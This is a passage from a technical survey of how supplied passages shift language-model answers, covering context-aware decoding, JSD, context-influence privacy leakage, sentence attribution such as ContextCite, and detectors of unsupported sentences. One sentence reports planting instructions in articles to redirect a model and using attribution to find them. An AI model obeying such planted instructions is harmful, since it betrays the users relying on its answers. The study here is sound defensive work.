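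With the faster estimate, well-known entities were as susceptible as obscure ones, contrary to the earlier result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that approximation error could explain the difference. The faster estimate agrees only loosely with sampling within each type of question, so it could easily miss a moderate effect, and the new result is weak evidence against the original finding. Using the same estimate, they also found that larger models were no less susceptible than smaller ones, and that instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) didn't reduce susceptibility.

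### Context-aware decoding

The same comparison can change what a model writes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA, an open model, still answered "Two" to the question of how many times Argentina had won. Their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), runs the model with and without the document at every token and boosts the tokens that the document made more probable:

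p_new(y) ∝ p(y | q, c) · [ p(y | q, c) / p(y | q) ]^α

The software then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In logarithms, the method adds α times the log-probability gap to each token's score. Equivalently, the software can multiply the token's logit with context by (1 + α) and subtract α times its logit without context, where logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Setting α to zero gives ordinary decoding.

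In the running example, the false passage raises the probability of Lyon from 0.05 to 0.65, and CAD with α = 1 raises it to 0.98. For the model that starts out wrong, with 0.90 on Lyon, a true passage raises Paris to 0.65 and CAD raises it to 0.98. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the formula can't distinguish a passage that corrects an error from one that introduces one.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with supporting documents in which a random name replaces the correct one. The expected answer is the replacement name, so the test measures how often the model follows the document. They also used MemoTrap, which asks for a proverb with an unusual ending ("Better late than early"), and ordinary questions with unaltered documents from Natural Questions (NQ). Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected one when α = 1.

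| Model | Decoding | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | Ordinary | 9.6 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | CAD | 37.7 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | Ordinary | 73.0 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | CAD | 77.1 | 88.7 | 82.5 |

CAD helped LLaMA on all three tests, but FLAN-T5, which already followed documents well, lost three points on ordinary questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's instruction tuning, which had included NQ. They used α = 0.5 for news summaries, and on one collection CAD raised LLaMA 30B's score on an automatic check of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8.

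### JSD as the strength of the adjustment

The fixed α is a weakness because most questions in practice involve little or no conflict. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found in *ADACAD* that CAD often damaged answers that were already right. When asked how many steps Toronto's CN Tower has, a model using CAD wrote about a man who had climbed them in 7 minutes and 52 seconds.

CAD can produce such answers by greatly increasing tiny probabilities. Suppose the true passage about Paris also mentions the Seine, and raises the probability of "Seine" as the next word a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01. "Paris" has a probability of 0.98, so without CAD the model would almost always answer correctly. But because of that thousandfold increase, CAD with α = 1 gives "Seine" about 90% of the probability.

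AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the passage, recalculated at every token. Wang and colleagues measure the divergence in bits, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the Seine example, α falls to about 0.04 and the word's probability stays just above 0.01. For the false passage, α is 0.33 and the probability of "Lyon" rises from 0.65 to 0.86.

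Wang and colleagues compared the methods on six question sets. These are the percentages of exact matches for Llama 3 70B:

| Question set | Ordinary | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (altered documents) | 55.7 | 81.3 | 70.1 |
| NQ | 44.1 | 34.1 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA | 90.2 | 54.6 | 88.8 |
| PopQA | 86.1 | 75.2 | 85.7 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 56.1 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| TabMWP (calculations from tables) | 66.7 | 48.6 | 67.1 |
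| Average | 66.5 | 55.8 | 68.7 |

AdaCAD avoids most of the damage, but its higher average for this model comes entirely from NQ-Swap. On the other five sets, ordinary decoding averages 68.6 and AdaCAD 68.4. In a fairer comparison using Llama 3 8B, CAD used the best fixed α for each question set, chosen using 500 validation questions. Excluding NQ-Swap, AdaCAD still averaged 62.6 and CAD 59.2.

To isolate the effect of conflict, the researchers also built a set of 500 questions without conflict by asking Llama 3 70B each question and writing its answer into the document. Ordinary decoding scored 88.2% on this set, AdaCAD 86.4% and CAD 64.0%. CAD reordered the twenty most probable tokens about as much on this set as on NQ-Swap (the rank correlation between the original and adjusted order was 0.57 on this set and 0.56 on NQ-Swap). AdaCAD changed the order less, and its correlations differed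 more between the two sets (0.94 without conflict, 0.86 with it).

### Answers that were already right

In NQ-Swap the document is always right by definition. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, asked what happens when the document is wrong and the model knows better. They put the existing methods into one formula with a single weight w:

p_new(y) ∝ p(y | q)^(1 − w) · p(y | q, c)^w

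At w = 0 the passage has no effect on the output, and at w = 1 the model decodes as usual with the passage in its context. CAD corresponds to w = 1 + α, so it always gives the passage more weight than ordinary decoding does. AdaCAD does the same whenever the JSD is above zero.

The log-odds of any two answers change linearly with w, so the preference between them switches at one weight at most. In the running example, the log-odds of Paris against Lyon are +2.89 without the false passage and −0.77 with it. They cross zero at w = 0.79, and any higher weight gives Lyon. For the model that starts out wrong, the switch from Lyon to Paris comes at the same weight, so no fixed w gives the right answer in both cases.

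For each model, the researchers classed a fact as known if the model answered three versions of the question correctly without context, and as wrongly known if it missed all three. They then supplied a correct or a false passage, with 400 questions for each combination. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of exact matches with the true answer among four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

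| Decoding | Model wrong, passage right | Model right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.50–91.25 | 1.00–5.25 | 64.75–93.75 |
| CAD | 21.75–70.50 | 0.25–0.75 | 21.25–72.50 |
| AdaCAD | 51.50–91.00 | 0.75–3.25 | 48.50–93.25 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.00–88.00 | 15.75–33.25 | 76.75–93.75 |

False passages already overturn nearly all correct answers under ordinary decoding, so CAD can do little to reduce the number of correct answers further in the middle column. For example, when the researchers asked for the capital of France, all four models answered Paris without a passage and Lyon with a false passage naming Lyon. The last column is better evidence of harm from the adjustment itself, because the model and the passage agree, leaving nothing to correct. Llama 3 8B falls from 64.75% to 21.25% with CAD, and to 48.50% with AdaCAD.

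Some of this loss comes from the scoring. Llama 3 8B tended to keep writing after the answer, copying a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids where the expected answer was "Sudan". Exact-match scoring marks this wrong, although a reader would not. Other failures were real. Qwen2.5 7B stopped early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral 7B sometimes wrote rows of underscores.

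The researchers' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, lets w fall below 1. If the model's top probability is higher with the passage than without it, w is 1 plus the JSD in bits. Otherwise, w is 1 minus the JSD. For the false passage about Lyon, the top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.65, so w is 0.67 and the model keeps Paris. But the model that started out wrong has the same probabilities with the answers exchanged, so this rule would make it keep Lyon despite the true passage. The rule relies on confidence as a sign of accuracy, which helps on average in these tests but fails when the model is confidently wrong.

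It also lowers some models' scores on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5 7B's score on NQ fell from 60.4% to 48.4%, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 31.6% to 36.4%. AdaCAD's results also vary between studies. For Llama 3 8B on NQ, Wang and colleagues report a small gain, from 44.6% to 45.5%, but Jiang and colleagues a loss, from 31.6% to 28.3%. The different starting scores suggest that prompts or other details of the set-up matter as much as the method.

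Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, focus on passages that should make no difference. Neutral regression is their term for such a passage changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Their method, NWCAD, copies the context-free distribution exactly if the JSD is at most 0.3 and the top token leads the runner-up by at least 0.3. Otherwise it uses the distribution with the passage if one token in it is far enough ahead, and a CAD-style mixture if not.

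One experiment added three kinds of passage to questions from Natural Questions (NQ): restatements of the correct answer, distractors with a plausible wrong detail such as a nearby year, and helpful passages for questions that the model had got wrong. On the distractor questions, Llama 3.1 70B answered 44.0% correctly without the passage and 36.4% with it, using ordinary decoding. With the passage included, it answered 30.4% correctly using AdaCAD, 26.6% using CAD and 46.0% using NWCAD. On the questions with helpful passages, it answered 43.9% correctly using ordinary decoding and 63.2% using NWCAD.

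The distractor results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B are less dependable. NWCAD scores 66% in the main results but 31% in a check on 100 questions, close to the 29% for ordinary decoding with the passage. Tao and Agrawal also describe distractors as non-informative, which is questionable for some of them. For example, the Articles of Confederation took effect in March 1781, but according to the distractor it took until 1780 to put the new government into operation, so a reader who trusted the passage would have reason to change the answer.

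The CAD-style mixture determined only 1–2% of the tokens. Removing it hardly changed the scores in a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing between the two original distributions.

### What JSD says about conflict

Wang and colleagues use JSD to measure conflict, but their control set shows that JSD can be high without conflict. They recorded the highest token-level JSD in each answer, which averaged 0.45 bits on NQ-Swap and 0.28 bits on questions where the document repeated the model's own answer. Documents also change the model's wording and certainty, and because only the highest value counts, one token affected in this way is enough to raise the result.

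JSD also rises when a passage fills a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose a model gives each of ten cities a probability of 0.10, and a true passage raises Paris to 0.98 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The JSD is 0.48 nats, about twice the 0.23 for the false passage about Lyon, although the model favored no city without the passage, so there was no learned answer to contradict. A low JSD may mean only that the model is equally uncertain with and without the passage. For this reason, Tao and Agrawal require the top token to have a clear lead.

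Their test of different JSD thresholds shows how much the cases overlap. It used a simpler version of NWCAD with only the rule for ignoring the passage. In the restatement and distractor columns, the model had answered every question correctly without context, so any score below 100% means some of those answers became wrong.

| Ignore the passage if JSD is at most | Restatement | Distractor | Helpful passage |
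|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 | 95.9% | 83.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.3 | 96.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 94.4% | 45.5% |

A higher threshold protects more correct answers but rejects more useful corrections. Tao and Agrawal chose 0.3 using the same questions they evaluated on, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic, although they reused the setting unchanged on two other models.

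Because JSD is symmetric, it can't show whether the model or the passage is right. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this by testing several signals for choosing between the two. Checking whether JSD exceeded 0.5 was clearly less accurate than comparing the model's confidence in the two runs, and checking whether the top token had changed was barely better than chance. When they replaced JSD with a constant strength of 0.5 in their own method, the score for Qwen2.5 7B on the three-way test fell from 63.3% to 59.9%, just above the 58.8% for ordinary decoding. They credit the choice of direction with the gain on questions where the model was right and the passage wrong, but with the constant strength the method kept only about a quarter of its overall gain. On the ordinary question sets, JSD again did better than the constant, at 40.1% against 37.8%, but ordinary decoding beat both at 41.5%.

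JSD is thus a reasonable guide to how strongly a passage affects the next token, and it can limit an adjustment where the passage has little effect. Treating it as a measure of contradiction, or as a reason to trust the passage, requires information that the two distributions do not contain. (Layer-by-layer studies of conflict, which look for such information inside the model, come later.)

### Sensitive documents and privacy

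A passage that strongly affects an answer can also reveal its contents through that answer. If an assistant has John Doe's address in a supplied document and prints it, the obvious conclusion is that the document leaked. But the model may have learned the address in training. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, separate the two by removing the document, or a stretch of it, and scoring the same answer again. For each token, their measure, context influence, is the size of the log-probability gap regardless of its sign:

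influence(yₜ) = | ln p(yₜ | D, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln p(yₜ | D without s, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) |

D is the document, and s is the part of it being tested, which can be one token or the whole document. The influence of s on an answer is the sum of its influence on each token in the answer.

The measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a result reveals about any one record in the data. A randomised procedure satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing one record never changes the probability of any set of outputs by more than a factor of e^ε. Here, the randomised procedure is sampling an answer from a language model, and the data is the supplied document.

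The running example shows why a ratio of probabilities measures leakage. Suppose an outsider thinks the model is equally likely to have had the passage about Lyon or not. The answer "Lyon" is 13 times as probable with the passage, so after seeing it the outsider can be 93% sure that the passage was there. The influence is ln 13, or 2.56 nats. The answer "Paris" is three times as probable without the passage, so it is evidence that the passage was absent. The formula ignores the sign because both answers reveal something about whether the passage was there.

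Differential privacy bounds the worst-case loss over all documents and outputs, while context influence measures the loss for one document and one answer that the model produced. Flemings and colleagues therefore present it as a lower-bound estimate for auditing, and a low value doesn't guarantee that another answer would reveal as little. Their sum can also exceed the change in the probability of the whole answer, because token gaps of +2 and −2 add up to 4 instead of cancelling. Repetition can make the measured influence too low, because removing one of two copies of an address may change little, as with the two passages that both named Lyon.

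The measure applies only when the software samples its answers at random, not when it always chooses the most probable token. The common practice of excluding unlikely tokens can also make the log ratio infinite, because a token may have a probability of zero in one run but not in the other.

To check the measure, the researchers compared GPT-Neo and OPT, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on medical questions accompanied by PubMed abstracts. Only GPT-Neo had been trained on PubMed abstracts, so they expected the supplied abstracts to influence OPT more. They generated 1,000 answers of up to 50 tokens with each model and also counted the answers that copied at least half their tokens from the abstract.

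| Model | Influence, ordinary decoding | Copied answers | Influence, amplified context | Copied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 45.7 | 47 | 98.0 | 151 |
| GPT-Neo | 38.8 | 54 | 77.9 | 206 |

GPT-Neo leaks more than OPT if leakage is measured by copying alone. Context influence ranks them the other way, as the researchers expected. However, the models differ in more than their exposure to PubMed. GPT-Neo's context influence was also lower on news summaries, at 77.9 against OPT's 85.2 with ordinary decoding, although another table in the paper gives OPT's value for both models. If 77.9 is correct, the gap between the models is 9% on news and 15% on medical questions, so PubMed may explain only part of the medical gap.

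The amplified columns use the same weighted formula as the decoding methods above, with w = 1.5, which is CAD with α = 0.5. The adjustment that makes a model more faithful to a document therefore also makes it reveal more of that document. For Llama 3 8B on news summaries, raising w from 1 to 1.5 increased the influence from 64.6 to 99.0 and the number of copied answers from 285 to 429. A measure of overlap with human summaries also rose, from 17.4 to 19.2. Lowering w to 0.5 cut the copied answers to 8, but the overlap fell to 10.3.

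Instruction tuning had an effect of similar size. The document's influence on Llama 3 8B's answers to the medical questions was 66.4 with instruction tuning and 37.0 without it. The first ten tokens of an answer depended most on the document. In tests on 100 documents, earlier parts of a document had more influence than later ones, so Flemings and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text near the end. This might lower the average leakage from models like OPT, but it doesn't protect the sensitive detail when a user asks for it directly.

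A low influence can also mislead readers about whether the information is private. GPT-Neo depends less on a supplied abstract perhaps partly because it saw that abstract in training. If so, it could reveal the contents to someone who never supplied the document.

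## Retrieved passages: which one supports the answer, and which sentence has no support

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context. Removing all the retrieved passages shows only their combined effect. A reader who wants to check an answer also needs to know which passage supports it and which of its sentences have no support. Researchers approach both problems by scoring the same fixed answer with different parts of the context removed.

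### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out attribution gives each passage sᵢ a score equal to the drop in the answer's log-probability when that passage alone is missing:

drop(i) = ln p(y | q, c) − ln p(y | q, c without sᵢ)

The same log-probability gap can score each passage if only that passage is removed and the others stay in the context. The scored units can be documents, paragraphs or sentences. A context with n units takes n + 1 runs, which is slow when n is the number of sentences in a long article.

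*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to speed up scoring an answer with each sentence removed. A language model's internal values for a token depend only on the text before it, so the software can store and reuse the values for everything before the removed sentence. This halves the arithmetic in theory and made the scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice. Another shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. The largest saving comes from using a small model of the same family to score the large model's answer.

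The shortcuts were tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For Llama 3.1 70B, the drop for a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the drops for its sentences. The 70-billion-parameter model's sentence scores correlated at 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and at 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model. With the shortcuts combined, attribution could run more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out.

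### ContextCite

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues remove many sentences at once and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Their method has five steps:

1. Let the model answer the question with the full context, and keep that answer fixed.
2. Make 32 or more reduced contexts. Each sentence stays or goes at random, with equal chances, so about half the context is missing each time.
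3. Score the fixed answer, or one statement in it, with each reduced context to get its probability p.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ). A probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds have no limits, which suits them better to a linear formula.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds as a constant plus one weight for every sentence that is present. The weights are the attribution scores.

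The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This is why 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences, as in an example about the weather in Antarctica. If only k of d sentences matter and their effects add up, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k · log d, so a longer context needs few extra runs.

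One HotpotQA question is which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama 3 70B answered Steven Wilson and named the album "Grace for Drowning". The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, the one listing King Crimson among Wilson's collaborators scored 5.17, and the one identifying the album as his scored 4.88. A sentence about the album's award nomination scored 2.93, although it supports no part of the answer. The scores measure what made the answer more probable, which may include text that only repeats the answer's subject.

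Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sentences are removed together. For the linear datamodeling score, they removed new random sets of sentences, predicted each result by adding up the weights of the remaining sentences, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. They used up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, news summaries and questions about whole Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. On the top-k drop, the comparison with leave-one-out is informative only when k is above one, because leave-one-out finds the largest single-sentence drop by definition.

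A high score can also mark text that should not have influenced the answer. The researchers planted instructions in articles to change the model's response, and the planted sentence received the highest score more than 95% of the time. The test sets were small, and the handwritten one had only 20 examples. The researchers also gave Llama 3 8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether its own answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking the same question with the whole context.

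This method also has the problem of fixed answers described earlier. If the context mentions a birth year and the answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source may barely change the second sentence's probability. Removing a sentence from the context can also change the meaning of the next one. If "Charlie lives in New York" is removed, the "he" in the following sentence may refer to someone else.

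### When two passages state the same fact

In the earlier example of two passages that both name Lyon, the model gives Lyon a probability of 0.65 with either passage or both, and 0.05 with neither. Leave-one-out therefore scores each passage zero, although removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.56 nats.

Such overlap is common among documents retrieved for the same query, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure outside text retrieval, in teams of AI agents where every agent has an identical copy. When one agent is removed, its copy can do whatever that agent did.

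Random removal helps because it sometimes takes out both passages. A passage's weight in a least-squares fit is the average effect of adding it, over all combinations of the others. For the first Lyon passage, the effect is 2.56 if the second is absent and 0 if it is present, so each passage gets 1.28. (ContextCite would use log-odds, where the full effect is 3.56 and each weight 1.78.)

The additive formula still gets the individual cases wrong. The best fit, measured from the context-free value, is 0.64 plus 1.28 for each passage present. It predicts 0.64, 1.92 and 3.20 for zero, one and two passages, but the true values are 0, 2.56 and 2.56.

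Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings among its members, use a different average. The method adds the passages one at a time and records how much each one raises the log-probability. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Whichever Lyon passage comes first contributes 2.56 and the other contributes 0, so each again gets 1.28.

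The two averages differ when there are more than two copies. With m copies, each copy comes first in 1/m of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2.56 / m. In the random-removal fit, a copy makes a difference only when all the others are absent, which is one of the 2^(m−1) combinations of the other copies. The table gives each copy's score, assuming a plain least-squares fit with unlimited runs. The last column gives the chance that none of 32 random removals takes out every copy.

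| Copies | Leave-one-out | Random removal | Shapley value | Chance that 32 runs miss the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 36% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 97% |

So 32 random removals work well for a fact that appears twice but poorly for one that appears five times. LASSO makes this slightly worse because its penalty pushes small weights to zero. *ContextCite* acknowledges that a linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggests setting a few removals aside to check the formula's predictions. That check can also miss the problem, since the extra removals are unlikely to take out every copy. The paper's evidence that few sentences matter misses repeated facts too, because it counts a sentence as relevant only if removing it alone changes the probability by a factor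 of two or more.

Shapley values always add up to the difference in score between the full context and no context, so the effect of repeated passages cannot disappear from the total. Calculating them exactly requires a score for every subset, which means 32 runs for 5 passages, 1,024 for 10 and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. They can also be estimated by sampling orders in which to add the passages, which takes up to n runs per order for n passages. Kernel SHAP instead fits a linear formula to the scores of a sample of subsets. It gives most weight to the nearly full and nearly empty subsets and forces the formula to match the scores for the full and empty contexts.

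A method that handles duplicates better does not always score better with the same number of runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their uniform sampling picked out sentences with larger top-k drops than Kernel SHAP did, especially with few runs.

*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of the computation by measuring whether each source supports the answer, not whether it changed the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer. A language model divides the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the weighted sum of its best rating for each key point. Exact Shapley values can then be calculated without further model calls. With m sources and n key points, the ratings take m × n calls, or as few as m or n if the software groups several ratings into each call.

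A check that takes less compute is to supplement leave-one-out with one run without context and compare the sum of the drops with the total gap. In the Lyon example, the drops add up to 0 and the gap is 2.56, so the passages share information, but this check can't identify which ones. When an answer needs two passages together, removing either one loses the whole effect, so the drops add up to twice the gap.

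The 0.97 correlation that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found suggests that sentences in the same HotpotQA paragraph rarely repeat each other, but it doesn't measure repetition between paragraphs. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, removing either one barely lowers the answer's probability, so the shortcut that keeps only high-scoring paragraphs would discard both.

### Spending the runs adaptively

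Leave-one-out and ContextCite choose their removals without looking at earlier results. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, let each result guide the next removal. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while losing as little as possible on the others. Here the machines are sentences, and each round tries a set of them:

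1. Start with a bell curve of plausible weights for each sentence, centred on zero.
2. Draw one weight at random from each sentence's curve.
3. Build a context from the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, and score the fixed answer with it.
4. Update the curves with the result, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Sentences that seem useful appear more and more often, but the random draws can still select sentences whose usefulness is uncertain. The result in step 3 is the answer's average log-probability per token. The table shows how far this average fell on HotpotQA when the researchers removed the three highest-scoring sentences. Llama 3.1 8B scored the answers, and SHAP is the Kernel SHAP method described above.

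| Method | 20 calls | 40 calls | 60 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| SHAP | 0.362 | 0.614 | 0.666 | 0.704 |

The bandit method was much better than SHAP at 20 calls, but its lead shrank as calls increased, and SHAP was slightly ahead at 100. On news summaries, the two were nearly equal at 40 calls, both for the top sentence and for the top three. Pan and colleagues also compared the scores with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for 200 HotpotQA questions. At 40 calls, the top-ranked sentence was one of these for 78% of questions with the bandit method and 68% with SHAP.

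In Pan and colleagues' comparison, ContextCite ranked third on HotpotQA at 40 calls, with a drop of 0.591, below SHAP's 0.614. ContextCite's developers reported the opposite order. They scored single sentences of each answer, while Pan and colleagues scored whole answers, and the software also differed, so neither comparison shows which method is better in general.

Pan and colleagues state that ContextCite requires the model's full logits, the raw scores for every token in the vocabulary. They therefore ran it on their own server and the other methods through commercial interfaces that return only token log-probabilities. The published ContextCite algorithm does not need full logits. "Logit" is also the statistical name for log-odds, and the algorithm uses the log-odds of a single number, the probability of the fixed answer. If L is the sum of the answer's token log-probabilities, then

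ln( p / (1 − p) ) = L − ln(1 − e^L)

The bandit method uses L divided by the number of tokens, so the same returned values are enough for both methods. For a long answer, p is so small that the last term is nearly zero and the log-odds nearly equal L. ContextCite's official software may read the full logits, as Pan and colleagues report, but the method does not require them. Precision could drop only if p is close to 1 and the interface rounds its log-probabilities.

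The adaptive choice may also handle repeated facts badly. Once the algorithm gives one Lyon passage a clearly positive weight, it includes that passage in most contexts, where the other passage adds nothing. One copy could then receive most of the credit. Pan and colleagues argue that the correlations between the method's weights capture such relations, and give an example in which two sentences about the plant genus Huernia have a correlation of 0.18. However, the update behind those correlations records only which sentences appeared together. The answer's scores affect the correlations only through the algorithm's later choices, so the example is weak evidence that the method recognises interchangeable sentences.

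### Scores for whole answers

All these methods are ways to find the passage that produced an answer, assuming one did. The same runs can also suggest that none did. If the answer is about as probable without the documents as with them, the documents may not support it.

*Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) uses this idea to define a score, PMI-Faith, for dialogue systems that answer from a document. The score is the response's log-probability with the document minus its log-probability without it, with the earlier conversation included in both runs. A response that ignores the document should have a similar probability in both runs, and therefore a low score.

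Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, developed a version for question answering. They drop function words and words that also occur in the question, because their probabilities tend to be similar in both runs. For the remaining words, they average 1/p in each run, which gives P(with) and P(without). Their score is equivalent to

ConSens = ( P(without) − P(with) ) / ( P(without) + P(with) )

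Adding a passage can change an answer's probability by between −1 and 1. The false passage raises the probability of "Lyon" by 0.86. The true passage raises the probability of "Paris" by only 0.04, because the model already gave "Paris" a high probability without it.

One example is the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist". It scores 0.91 with a passage about his work on protein design and −0.94 with a passage calling him a footballer. An average of 1/p depends mostly on the least probable words, which here are "biochemist" and "computational". The word "biologist" has almost no effect because it is easy to guess after "computational", whatever the context.

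Vankov and colleagues used a separate model, Llama 3.2 1B, to score answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4o. In one test, ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with a Wikipedia passage and once from memory, and the score separated the two with an AUC of 0.92. Another test used 657 questions about biomedical abstracts and compared each full abstract with a copy missing the two sentences the question was based on. The score separated these versions with an AUC of 0.93, while a judging method based on GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.75. When the context held three abstracts, removing the one the question was about lowered the score more than removing either of the others in 89% of cases.

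In these tests, either the whole answer came from the context or its key evidence was missing. RAG systems often fail less visibly, by adding one invented sentence to an otherwise accurate answer. Bouke tested whether the gap can be used to find that sentence.

### Bouke's detector of unsupported sentences

The detector needs no training. It averages the gap over the tokens of each sentence and flags sentences with a low average as possibly unsupported. Bouke divided each context into five chunks, so the scorer runs seven times per answer, but the gap uses only the runs with the full context and with no context.

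He used three collections with labels for unsupported content:

- **RAGTruth:** 600 answers with 4,191 sentences, of which 534 are unsupported. The tasks are summarising, describing structured data and answering questions.
- **TofuEval:** 884 summaries of 50 meetings, with 446 unsupported sentences out of 2,415.
- **RAGBench:** 598 short answers to questions in six fields, with 776 unsupported sentences out of 2,951.

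The development set contained 60 per cent of the source documents and the test set contained the rest, with all examples from the same source in the same set. This matters most for TofuEval, where a classifier trained on one summary of a meeting could otherwise recognise the wording of another summary of that meeting in the test set. For the gap, the development set is needed only to choose an alarm threshold, which does not affect the AUC.

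The six scorers were three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their AUCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.717 to 0.745. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is with the full context, had AUCs from 0.597 to 0.666. The table compares Qwen2.5 14B as the scorer with dedicated checkers, using the best version of each.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
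|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Gap and other features, trained | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Gap, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

The trained version combines the gap with the drops for single chunks, two JSD values, perplexity and length. An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, while AlignScore and MiniCheck are trained to check a claim against a source. MiniCheck scored 0.831 when it read the full context at once and 0.792 when it read one chunk at a time. The judge is a 14-billion-parameter model that classifies each sentence as supported or not supported by the context.

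A detector with an AUC of 0.745 is useful for deciding what a person should check first, but it would make many errors as an automatic filter. The trained version detected invented details (0.770) and contradictions of the source (0.777) about equally well.

ContextCite's scores work about as well as the gap for detecting unsupported text, although its developers did not design it for that. Bouke used the largest positive weight among the chunks as the measure of support.

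### Why JSD does worse than the gap

Bouke also measured how much the whole next-token distribution changed, using the average JSD between the runs with and without context and the largest average JSD from removing one chunk. Each used alone, these features reached AUCs of only 0.65 and 0.61 on RAGTruth. Perplexity, which doesn't compare runs, reached 0.66.

He does not test the reasons, but the formula suggests several. JSD compares the predictions at a position and ignores the word that the answer contains there. If the passage names Lyon as the capital of France, an answer that continues "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" has support, and one that continues with "Paris" contradicts the passage. The JSD at that word is 0.23 in both cases, because the preceding text is the same. The gap is +2.56 for "Lyon" and −1.10 for "Paris". A detector that treats a high score as a sign of support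 would therefore accept "Paris" if it used JSD, but flag it if it used the gap.

JSD also responds to changes in the probabilities of tokens that the answer doesn't contain. At the start of a sentence, a document makes many new continuations probable, whichever one appears in the answer. When JSD is averaged over the answer's tokens, these changes can hide the changes at the words that state the claim.

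Another drawback of JSD is that it cannot exceed ln 2. Suppose that only two continuations are possible, and a passage raises the probability of one from 0.05 to 0.95. The gap is 2.94 and the JSD is 0.49. If the probability had started at one in a million, as it might for a rare name, the gap would be 13.8 but the JSD only 0.59. JSD therefore compresses the scores of names and figures that are hardest to guess without the source, even though these are the clearest sign that a sentence depends on it.

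JSD still contains a little extra information. Adding the context-free JSD to the gap raised the AUC from 0.745 to 0.753, and all six features together reached 0.763. The result applies to finding unsupported sentences. (A method called ARC-JSD uses the divergence for a different purpose, ranking the context sentences behind an answer, and comes later with the study of model internals.)

### Cost and the suggested passage

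The gap with the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer requires the least computation, about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence. The judge requires 20,376 billion, or 47 times as many, but has a higher AUC (0.853 against 0.717). The best trained detector, which uses the 14-billion-parameter scorer, requires 17,897 billion, almost as many as the judge.

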